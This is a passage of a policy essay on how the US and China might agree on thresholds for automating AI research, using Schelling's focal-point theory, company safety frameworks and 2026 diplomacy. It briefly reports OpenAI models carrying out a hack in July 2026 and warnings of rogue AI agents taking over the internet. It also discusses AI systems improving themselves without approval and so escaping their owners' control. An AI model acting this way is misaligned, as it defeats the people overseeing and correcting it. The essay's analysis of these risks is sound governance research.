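| When | Over decades | On a particular day | On a particular day |
| How others can tell | Temperature records averaged over many years | Earthquake sensors and, from 1990, measurements on site | Earthquake sensors, except for the smallest explosions |
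| How others can reply in kind | By emitting more, which harms everyone | By testing larger weapons | By testing again |

An identifiable violator is probably the most important of these. No government can break the 1.5°C limit alone, so none has to answer for breaking it. The Paris Agreement asks each country for a pledge, but countries chose their own numbers and expressed them in different ways, some as total emissions and others relative to economic output or to a forecast. This makes it hard to tell whether two similar countries are making similar efforts.

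Measurement matters too, but the limit on nuclear test yields held even though American estimates of Soviet yields were badly wrong for years. The two sides at least agreed on what they were trying to measure and could improve their methods. Climate scientists measure global temperature far more accurately than anyone measured Soviet explosions, but this has not helped hold countries to a temperature target, because the measurement does not show which countries are at fault.

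Reciprocity gave each superpower a reason to stay below 150 kilotons, since its rival could have resumed large tests within months. But a country that raised its own emissions to punish another would hurt itself and every bystander. Other penalties can give countries a reason to comply. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside. If losing that trade is worse than cutting production of the banned chemicals, each country wants to join as long as the others do.

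The comparison is an imperfect test because the 150-kiloton limit was also much easier to obey. Two states gave up some large nuclear tests, while the temperature targets require nearly two hundred states to replace most of their energy supply. A 5-kiloton limit would have interfered with far more weapons work, and the superpowers might have cheated or never signed.

A limit on automated AI research would resemble the limit on the size of nuclear tests in that a particular state could breach it. But earthquake sensors can detect nuclear tests, and no equivalent exists for measuring the share of a laboratory's research that AI systems do. The leading state could also lose far more by stopping at 80 per cent automation than states lost by giving up large nuclear tests.

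## Which automation thresholds could serve as a focal point

Schelling suggested an exercise for finding out which limits people could settle on without consulting each other. Each person separately writes out a proposed limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like. They can specify the size of the weapons, who may use them, how often, on what targets, and whether a warning must come first. They can also propose no limits, or no nuclear weapons at all. They win a prize only if they all write the same proposal, so a sensible proposal wins nothing if nobody else thinks of it.

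Schelling predicted that people would tend to match on simple, qualitative limits, and that those who chose anything else would find few or no matches. He gave no results and did not claim that the exercise could prove which limits would last. But the exercise gives a definite meaning to the idea that one limit is more obvious than another.

### Two delegations with a blank page

An American and a Chinese delegation could play the same game with limits on the automation of AI research. With nuclear weapons, players can choose "none at all". The equivalent here would be no use of AI in AI research, but leading laboratories already have AI write much of their code, so neither delegation would expect the other to propose it. The remaining all-or-nothing line is at full automation, where research goes on without any people. This most obvious limit on automation is also about the loosest, whereas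 the most obvious limit on nuclear weapons, no use, is the strictest.

The delegations might be less likely to write the same limit if they try for a stricter one. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 60 per cent chance of writing "no fully automated AI research" and a 5 per cent chance of writing each of eight other limits, such as 50, 80 or 90 per cent automation. They then write the same limit with probability 0.6² + 8 × 0.05², or 38 per cent. If both reject full automation because it comes too late and choose evenly among the other eight, that chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

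Real delegations could discuss which threshold to choose, which the exercise does not allow. But no agreement covers every case, and the exercise helps predict how each side would guess the other will interpret the agreement in the cases it leaves out.

### Five candidates compared

A useful line must be a focal point, and the other side must also be able to see a breach and have time to respond. A breach should also be evidence of what the rival will do next, because that evidence gave the defender a reason to act in the worked example about enforcement. The table compares five possible limits on these criteria.

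| Limit | Differs in kind? | Close rivals | Can the other side see a breach? | What a breach suggests about the next step | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No research without human researchers | Yes | Few | Hardly, if a few people stay on | A full recursion | Least |
| No self-improvement without explicit human approval | Yes | Several wordings | No, since approvals are internal records | Recklessness or loss of control | Little, if approval is a formality |
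| A percentage of research tasks or code | No | Dozens | No | Little | Ample at 50%, little at 95% |
| A multiple of research speed | No | Twofold, fivefold, tenfold and others | Only from results, months later | Faster progress to come | More at twofold than at fivefold |
| A cap on computing power | No | A few powers of ten | Better than the others | Little, since large training runs have many uses | Most |

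### Keeping a token human

The line at "no human researchers" is close to the trigger Hendrycks gave as an example for MAIM, and it would probably do best in the delegations' game. Crossing it would also be strong evidence that a government intended a recursion, since it would have let its laboratories dismiss their last researchers despite a known red line.

A laboratory could evade a red line against removing all human researchers by keeping one on the payroll. A professor at a Chinese university told Field and colleagues that once AI systems can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will do whatever they can to remove people. If a red line forbids them to remove the last few, the easiest way to comply is to keep those few and give them nothing important to do.

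The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a red line in Beijing that requires more than having a human present. Field and colleagues quote two versions. The shorter is "No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval". Under the longer one, no AI system should *be able to* do this without explicit human approval *and assistance*.

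These differences affect what counts as a breach. The longer version says "be able to", which forbids a capability, so a company could breach it by owning a capable model, even if it never set that model to work on its successor. The shorter version forbids only the act. "Assistance" requires a person to help with the work, whereas approval can be just a signature.

Suppose AI systems in a laboratory propose 2,000 changes to a model each day, and one person approves each of them in an eight-hour shift. That leaves about 14 seconds for each change. Every change has explicit human approval, but the research is effectively automated. The two governments could close this loophole by requiring a researcher to spend at least half an hour on each change, which would take 125 people working full time. But the limit would then be a number again, with no obvious reason to choose 30 minutes rather than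 20.

"Improve itself" is also hard to define. Companies already use AI models to write training code and to grade newer models' answers. One objection in the interviews was that a strict reading might cover even a compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and makes them run faster.

Even a nominal approval has some value, because the person who signs can refuse or tell outsiders what is happening. A company that skips the approval can't claim that it misjudged a percentage. The rule is also easy for both sides to accept, because it applies equally to each and because a system that improves itself without permission has escaped its owner's control, which the owner's government should fear as much as any rival does. It is probably the best of the five as a statement of principle, but among the worst as a trigger for sabotage, since a foreign government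 would need a laboratory's internal records to know that anyone had broken it.

### How a percentage reads in practice

A threshold of 80 per cent is less exact than it sounds unless it specifies what is being measured. AI could write most of a laboratory's code while people still steer or contribute to nine in ten code changes and research goes hardly any faster than before.

How automated the laboratory is depends on the measure. AI writes more than half of the code, 10 per cent of changes need no human at all, and the effect of automation on progress is close to nothing. A rival government looking for a reason to accuse the laboratory could accurately cite the first measure, and the laboratory's own government could answer just as accurately with either of the others.

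A laboratory could also lower its automation figure without changing how it works. Suppose AI systems make 900 changes a day on their own and people help with another 100, so 90 per cent are automated. If the engineers split each of their own changes into three, 900 of 1,200 changes are automated, and the resulting 75 per cent meets an 80 per cent limit. Counting research tasks instead of code changes would not help much, because someone has to list the tasks and decide how much each one counts.

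A percentage therefore has close rivals in two respects, because the delegations would need to choose both a number and what to count. The choice of what to count matters more. Raising the limit from 80 to 85 per cent makes a small difference, but counting unaided changes instead of lines of code lowers the figure for the laboratory in the first example from above 50 per cent to 10 per cent.

### What the companies chose

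The leading American companies' published safety frameworks include thresholds for automated AI research, mostly defined by the speed of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) sets its threshold at AI that compresses two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. OpenAI's "Critical" level applies when AI produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains this pace for several months. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for AI that has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but doesn't specify a multiple.

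Three companies with similar technology, each able to read what the others had published, made different choices. One chose a factor of two, another a factor of five, and the third no factor, and they measured from different baselines. This is about the closest anyone has come to running Schelling's exercise on automation, but it is a weak test because the companies weren't trying to match and nobody offered a prize. Still, if one multiple were the obvious choice, at least two of them would probably have chosen it.

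The companies agree more closely when they describe a kind of system than when they give a number. OpenAI's other indicator for the Critical level is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and Google DeepMind has a separate level for full automation. Until February 2026, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. All three describe AI that replaces a researcher, though they differ on which kind of researcher. Schelling would have expected the companies to share a qualitative idea like this even though their numbers differ.

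A threshold stated as a multiple of speed can be as ambiguous as one stated as a percentage. Readers of Anthropic's new policy asked whether doubling the rate of progress referred to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 the company clarified that it meant capabilities. Researchers who get through twice as much work are in one sense twice as productive, but capabilities won't improve twice as fast if experiments still wait in the same queue for chips.

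A threshold based on speed can also be confirmed only after the fact. OpenAI's example of the accelerated pace is a new generation every four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks per generation at the 2024 pace. If "several months" means three, the laboratory will complete more than three generations, or about 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before it meets the condition. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* adds that the threshold has no working definition of a generational improvement, no way to compare releases, and no figure for "several months".

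Its suggested replacement is a halt when AI reaches a time horizon of two months, as measured by an independent body. The nonprofit evaluator METR devised this measure, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. One advantage is that outsiders with access to a model can test it. But one month and three months are obvious alternatives to two. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that they planned on the horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, raising the limit from one month to two gives the laboratory only four more months of development. That difference is hardly enough to justify a crisis, and a government that concedes it will find the next doubling just as hard to oppose.

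Even developers have trouble telling whether their models have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older threshold, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgement than it would like. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version of that framework, finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. If a company's own staff, with full access to the model, are unsure whether it has reached a threshold, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be able to tell.

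Outsiders may also disagree with the company in public. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that, after a hack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, several experts said the company appeared to have reached the Critical level, at which it had pledged to pause development. They were judging a publicly known incident against a published threshold. Two rival governments would have to settle the same kind of question with less information and a greater incentive to interpret the evidence in their own favor.

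These thresholds have not had much chance to become precedents either. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, was the ninth in less than three years. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic had committed to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, and that it dropped this commitment partly because competitors had not made a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap if it reaches the automated research threshold. OpenAI's policy has been steadier, and in May OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, whether or not the company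 plans to release the model.

Anthropic's reason for dropping its trigger is the one we would expect from Schelling's theory. If a company observes a limit alone and doesn't expect its competitors to follow, the limit only puts it at a disadvantage.

### A cap on computing power

A limit on computing power restricts something AI research needs, whether people or AI systems do the research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop AI development before any system can automate AI research. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

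It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a secret cluster of the permitted size would reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations in around a week, but would need around two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

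A cap has some advantages as a focal point. People usually write numbers this large as powers of ten, so the delegations would choose among perhaps four candidates rather than a hundred percentages. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risks, which makes that figure a strong rival to 10²⁴. A cap is also much easier to monitor than the other thresholds, because frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Scher and colleagues propose tracing the chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence and inspections, and then checking how each facility uses them.

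Visibility matters for stability as well as for catching cheats. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that a world of mutual sabotage threats stays stable only if states can see into and disrupt each other's AI projects. Both are probably easy now because training needs so much hardware, but this could change. They add that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for a rival state to see in.

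However, a cap on training compute limits automation only indirectly. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous capabilities, and they choose a low figure because a high one could be disastrous. Better algorithms also weaken the cap. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If new methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, then after two years a developer could match R1 without exceeding the cap.

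A laboratory could also stay within the cap and use thousands of copies of an existing model to develop those better algorithms. The agreement therefore also restricts research that advances frontier AI, and inspectors would have to work out whether chips were training new models or running old ones. Enforcing the research restriction requires finding out what people and machines inside a laboratory are working on, which is the problem the cap was meant to avoid.

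The cap would also be hard to establish through a tacit understanding, because developers have already passed 10²⁴ and would have to retreat. Until they did, a government that trained another model above the cap would show only that it wanted what everyone else had. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### Standing out or leaving time

The lines that stand out most are therefore late and easy to evade by keeping a token human involved, while lines that leave a comfortable margin don't stand out from other possible numbers. In the essay for MIRI, Abecassis argues for an earlier line even if it looks arbitrary. Abecassis calls waiting until a rival deploys systems capable of a recursion "as late in the game as one could possibly react", because systems that write ordinary software one week could soon after be working on a weapon that disables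 a nuclear arsenal, and no government could watch closely enough or act quickly enough to be sure of stopping them. Abecassis would draw the line at making advanced chips or concentrating them in datacentres, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which is plenty of time to disrupt it. If the recursion were faster, they say, the inspections that MAIM calls for would let states commit to earlier red lines with wider margins.

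In a simple model, AI systems do a share *a* of the research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace. The work then takes 1 − *a* of the time it used to, so research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The table shows how long a laboratory would need to do what used to be three years of research.

| Share automated | Speed-up | Time for three years' research |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 18 months |
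| 80% | 5 times | 7 months |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 months |
| 95% | 20 times | 1.8 months |
| 99% | 100 times | 11 days |

These times are minimums, since AI systems also take time and experiments need chips. In 11 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, participants mentioned computing power as a limit on progress. We also don't know whether three years is the right distance. But the pattern probably holds despite these complications. Going from 79 to 80 per cent raises the maximum speed-up from about 4.8 to 5, while going from 98 to 99 per cent doubles it from 50 to 100. The critics' claim that neighbouring points on the scale differ little is therefore fair for the middle of the scale but not for the top end.

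If a government takes two months to detect a breach and two more to confirm it, decide and act, a line at 80 per cent would leave it time to spare, but one at 90 per cent would not. On this model, Abecassis's dispute with Hendrycks and Khoja is mostly about how fast a recursion would go compared with a government's response. Hendrycks and Khoja may be right about the typical projection, but a state that relies on it will have no second chance if the projection is wrong.

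Their fallback has a different weakness. Inspections could make an earlier line enforceable, but they would not make it stand out from the alternatives, and the two states would still prefer different lines.

Governments could ease the conflict by attaching different consequences to different thresholds. Scher and colleagues already separate a monitored range from a prohibited one. If crossing an early threshold led only to a demand for inspection, it would matter less that the figure was debatable, because no government would be going to war over one percentage point. Governments could then resort to sabotage only after a more conspicuous act, such as the expulsion of inspectors. This would make the early threshold easier to accept, though a state that intends to automate in secret would refuse the inspectors from the start.

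### What AI researchers think of red lines

AI researchers take the danger seriously but are much less sure about drawing lines. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would speed up all the other risks. In 17 interviews, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

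Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea. One defended crude rules, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", but even supporters saw problems. A former company researcher complained that a line set too early would hold back useful work and one set too late would be useless. Another researcher, still at a company, expected that a near-term threshold might be crossed without much consequence and would then look silly. A third called verification "a nightmare". The forecasting researcher's point that more concrete lines track the danger less closely applies to the five candidates. Inspectors could check a cap of 10²⁴ operations by counting, but that number may have little to do with the danger. A ban on recursion addresses the danger directly but leaves them nothing to count.

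Almost all the participants favoured transparency, and five preferred it to fixed thresholds. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and which models they used internally. The reports on internal models would matter to a rival state, because many of the most capable models may never be released. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. If the half who expected secrecy are right, the models that matter most will be the hardest for outsiders to test, and a limit based on a benchmark or a time horizon will depend on access that companies have reason to refuse.

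The interviewers also asked what milestones would show that AI progress was about to accelerate. The answers varied widely, much as Schelling's theory suggests they would when people aren't trying to match each other's answers. People who do try usually agree more often. Coding ability came up most often, eight times. One person named 10,000 lines of correct code, and another named tasks that take a person 40 hours. Others suggested a tenfold gain in researchers' output, a model that trains another model unaided, or the point at which people can no longer understand how a model works.

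Which thresholds stand out may also depend on the country. The professor from China said that most people there who discuss an intelligence explosion consider it impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly want to make money from applications. This is one person's impression, which Field and colleagues treat as speculative. If Chinese officials share this view, a ban on recursion would be less prominent in Beijing than in Washington. It might also be easier to agree on, since a government gives up little by renouncing something it doesn't expect to have.

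The interviews suggest another possible line, which is qualitative and comes before full automation. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and most expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two rivals could agree that AI systems may run experiments but people must choose them. This rule resembles Schelling's example of sending an ally equipment but no troops. It would also keep a person at the slowest step, so the research could not run entirely at machine speed.

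A developer could still evade such a line by keeping a token human involved. An AI system could present a researcher with ten ideas in order of promise, and the researcher could approve the first one every time. Two participants thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, and once AI systems can do that, the researcher has little reason to overrule them. A rival watching the datacentre from outside would see the same experiments whether the researcher was judging the ideas or just approving the first one.

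## How rival states could come to share an arbitrary threshold

A threshold such as 80 per cent automation would leave governments time to react, but it is no more obvious than 70 or 85. It might become more obvious if one government announced it, an outside body recommended it, or both governments agreed on it and then built up a record of keeping to it.

### Announcing a line

In one of Schelling's puzzles, two players win money only if they choose the same letter from K, G, W, L and R. The letters are worth different amounts to each player, and neither knows the other's prizes. One player proposes R, which would win them $5. Before the partner can reply, the organiser forbids further talk. The partner would get $5 for L but only $2 for R.

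Eight of the nine people in the partner's position chose R anyway, and so did five of the eight who had proposed it. If every proposer played every partner, they would match on R about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for players choosing at random. The sample is tiny, but Schelling's explanation is plausible. R was the only letter anyone had mentioned, so a player who wanted to avoid it had no idea which other letter to choose. Schelling thought people would still choose R if the organiser swapped the two players' prizes after the proposal.

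The same reasoning applies when the partner rejects a proposal. If the partner says "not R" and the talk ends there, nothing distinguishes the other four letters from one another, so both players may return to R. A counterproposal weakens R much more than a refusal does, because it gives the players a second letter to consider.

Poland's eastern border is a possible real example. In July 1920 the British foreign secretary, Lord Curzon, proposed a line to end the war between Poland and Soviet Russia. The Soviet government rejected it, and the peace treaty of 1921 put the border well to the east. But in 1945 Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin returned to the Curzon Line with small adjustments, and the border still roughly follows it. The Red Army's control of Poland explains why Stalin could move the border so far, but not why he stopped there. (The line also roughly matched the eastern limit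 of the mainly Polish areas, so its history isn't the only possible reason.)

A government could denounce a rival's automation threshold and still use the figure in its own planning if it knew of no other. But the players in Schelling's coordination games both wanted to match each other's choices. Pakistan wanted no limit on its uranium enrichment, and President Reagan's announcement of one did not stop it. An announcement is therefore most likely to work when both governments would accept some limit and are unsure only where to set it. It would probably also help if the announcing government promised to observe the threshold in its own laboratories.

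### Law as a focal point

Schelling imagined a bystander who starts directing traffic when the lights fail at a busy junction. The bystander has no authority and cannot fine anybody, but drivers would probably obey. A driver told to stop can see the bystander waving on cars from the other road, and stops to avoid a crash.

Richard McAdams applies this idea to law in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*. Scholars usually explain obedience to law by fear of punishment or respect for authority. McAdams adds that a law can work just by making one outcome salient, provided that both sides in a dispute would rather give way than fight. Both then expect the side favoured by the law to insist, so the other side gives way.

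This is hard to test on real laws, because they usually come with penalties and some moral authority. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2003) therefore began with a game that didn't mention law. In each of about nine rounds, students met a new opponent and chose whether to be aggressive or give way. If only one player was aggressive, that player got $2 and the other got nothing. If both gave way, each got $1. If both were aggressive, each lost $1.

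In some sessions, a spinner or a student leader publicly indicated which player should be aggressive and which should give way. The researchers picked some leaders by lottery and others by a quiz on a recent election, and told everyone they could ignore the suggestion. The last column of the table assumes that all players were equally likely to follow the suggestion.

| Source of the suggestion | Players whose choice matched it | Chance that both players' choices matched it |
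|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 26% |
| Spinner | 65% | 42% |
| Leader picked by lottery | 74% | 55% |
| Leader picked by quiz | 76% | 58% |

Even a random device changed people's behaviour when everyone could see it. Leaders picked by quiz did significantly better than the spinner, but the difference between the two kinds of leader was too small to draw a conclusion from. The students also came to see the suggestions as a standard of fairness, and thought aggression considerably less fair when it went against a suggestion.

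McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, then tested law itself. In one experiment, 361 people imagined that somebody had stolen their cat and sold it to an innocent buyer. The owner and the buyer each had to decide whether to insist on having the cat, without knowing the other's choice. Some participants learned that the law favoured the buyer, but also that neither side could afford to sue and that the police and courts would do nothing. In the other experiment, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract with only the compensation for a breach still in dispute. Some learned that if the contract did not mention compensation, the law would supply the kind the other side preferred.

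Each experiment had a version in which the best choice depended on what the other side did. If both sides insisted on having the cat, for example, it would go to a distant shelter and might die. In a control version, insisting was the best choice whatever the other side did, so there was nothing to coordinate. If people gave way only out of respect for the law, the law should have had the same effect in both versions.

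| Dispute | Anything to coordinate? | Insisted when the law favoured neither side | Insisted when the law favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Yes | 44% | 27% |
| Cat | No | 66% | 64% |
| Contract | Yes | 72% | 42% |
| Contract | No | 90% | 78% |

The law made a significant difference only when there was something to coordinate. This supports the theory, although in the cat dispute the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant. The disputes were also imaginary, so nobody lost anything by being generous.

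In the cat dispute, 97 people said they had chosen what they thought was deserved, and they paid almost no attention to the law. This is discouraging for rival states, because a government that believes it has earned its lead in AI, or that its rival gained one unfairly, might behave the same way.

Still, these results are better than those with the labels X and Y, where a difference of ten cents ruined coordination. The suggestions may have worked better because they were explicit and public, so nobody had to guess whether the opponent had noticed them. In the game with the spinner, the suggestions also favoured different players in different rounds. If everyone followed them, each player could expect $1 a round, compared with 50 cents if everyone chose at random. An automation threshold, by contrast, would always favour the same state.

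McAdams and Nadler expect law to have this effect only if the rule is clear and public and no other outcome is more salient. The effect also disappears if one side values what is in dispute more than it fears conflict. A government that thought superintelligence was worth a war would have no reason to follow a suggested threshold.

Their theory also partly addresses the temptation to cheat. Residents who fish in the same bay can each gain by catching too much, but if they expect to share the bay for years, they can sustain restraint by threatening to overfish in return. They still have to agree on what restraint means, since they could limit the number of licences, the catch or the length of the season. A public rule can settle this even if no authority enforces it. Similarly, the threat of sabotage could give two states a reason to hold back, and an outside proposal could settle what counts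 as a breach.

There is some evidence that this works between governments. McAdams and Nadler cite research by Ginsburg and McAdams that found states are most likely to comply with the International Court of Justice in disputes that require coordination. An outside body would not have to prove that 80 per cent automation is special. Schelling thought fact-finding reports helped negotiators mainly by giving them a specific suggestion, and less through the facts themselves. Finding a body that both Washington and Beijing listen to would be harder.

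### Agreement followed by practice

Governments can also negotiate a figure. The agreement gives both sides the same text, and each year of compliance gives them more reason to expect each other to comply the next year.

The SALT II treaty, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1979, set an initial limit of 2,400 long-range nuclear missiles and bombers for each side, with lower limits on particular types of weapon. The Senate never approved the treaty and Ronald Reagan disliked it, but his administration broadly kept to its limits for years, provided the Soviet Union did too. In November 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of the lower limits by equipping one more bomber with cruise missiles. The two governments had kept an unratified agreement working for seven years, but either could still end it alone.

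The superpowers could count each other's missile silos and bombers with satellites. There is much less to see when a laboratory refrains from automating its research, so years of compliance could be indistinguishable from years of successful concealment. Regular inspections would create a visible record of compliance. Governments might also begin with a limit that neither finds hard to accept, since the experiments with coloured pies suggest that practice in easy cases helps in harder ones.

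### Competing proposals and moving lines

A proposal loses much of its force when there is a rival one. Suppose the partner in the letter game had also managed to propose a letter, L, and both players knew that each would get $5 for matching on their own letter and $2 for matching on the other's. In the mixed equilibrium, each insists on their own letter with probability 5/7, so they match with probability 2 × 5/7 × 2/7, or about 41 per cent. Each player's expected payoff is then about $1.43, less than the $2 the partner would have got by accepting R.

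Several proposals for limiting automated research already exist. Hendrycks would draw a line at an intelligence recursion, Scher and colleagues would cap computing power, and the scientists who met in Beijing would require human approval before an AI system improves itself. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2026, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, which delays superintelligence until 2040 (80,000 Hours, 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*). Most of these proposals concern AI that improves AI, so they compete less as focal points than four different percentage thresholds would, but they still differ on what would count as a breach.

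Each government would also favour the proposal that suited it. Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining goes into framing the problem before talks begin. If a committee has to divide a cost, it matters whether its terms of reference mention "dues" or "taxes", and which statistics its staff prepare. In talks about automation, a table of each country's chips would tend to suggest a cap on computing power, and a table of how much code AI writes would tend to suggest a percentage limit. A negotiator who fails to get the framing they want can still confuse the issue by finding several definitions for every term, which Schelling compares to drowning a signal in noise. It would be easy to do this with "automation", "research" and "human approval".

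The US and Chinese governments may also disagree about what is salient, or even about what they have agreed. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports a cooler response from China's foreign ministry, which said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term. If the governments can give different accounts of an agreement about one term, they could easily do the same with a definition of automated research.

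Even a line that both sides recognise will lose credibility if they keep redrawing it. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen again from the record alone, after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A line that nobody has tested has an estimated 1/2 chance of holding. After governments have moved it *n* times without ever defending it, the estimate is 1/(*n* + 2), so three moves reduce it to 1/5. Real governments know more about each other than this, but repeated retreats would lower their confidence in the line in much the same way.

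The direction of the change probably matters too. Loosening a limit that an AI company has just passed rewards the company for passing it, whereas tightening a limit, as governments did when they added 1.5°C to the 2°C target, rewards no one for exceeding it. Since AI companies may reach a threshold within months, governments would often be tempted to loosen it. They could limit the harm to the agreement by settling in advance when and how to revise the figure, so that any change would follow the agreement's own terms.

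### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The clearest precedent for an American and Chinese limit on AI comes from a meeting in Lima in November 2024, where Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The limit has some advantages as a focal point, since it is qualitative, applies equally to both sides and is easy to accept if neither wants to delegate that decision to a machine. But the leaders set up no way to check compliance and did not say what would follow a breach.

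In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Amodei warned in an essay that swarms of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, quickly agreed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the main measures: Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and democracies would set common safety standards and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. None of these measures limits automation, and a call to slow down doesn't specify where rivals should stop.

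The reaction to Amodei's plan shows how people may discount a proposal because of who makes it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya complained that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. After the essay, Anthropic's policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to countries such as China. Officials in Beijing could reasonably suspect that a threshold proposed by an American company was meant to keep them behind.

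The two governments were also sending mixed signals. Just before his September summit with Xi in Washington, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and he said this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Yet American and Chinese officials had just held talks on AI (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). In China's account of the summit, Xi told Trump that they could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

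Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after the United States had tightened restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control. These positions are compatible, since a government can reject global regulation and still accept a limit that binds its main rival, but they don't settle what the guardrails will be.

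The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes a narrower understanding about major strikes and notes that neither side has explained how it will work. These are very different limits, so even this agreement needs further definition.

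Chinese interest in automated research may be growing. In November 2026 an essay from Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This fits poorly with the Chinese professor's impression, a year earlier, that few people there expected one soon. The essay makes officials in both capitals more likely to recognise the danger that a recursion line is meant to prevent, though it does not commit the Chinese government to anything.

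None of these statements includes an automation threshold, and no government appears to have announced one elsewhere, although officials may have discussed the idea in private. The two governments do share a phrase, "human control", which they have applied to nuclear weapons and then, more loosely, to other military decisions. If they extend it to AI research, the most likely result is a rule that people must approve any AI system's attempt to improve itself, rather than a percentage. That would be a bigger step than the earlier ones, because commanders generally want to keep control of their weapons, while AI companies have a commercial reason to remove people from research once they slow it down.
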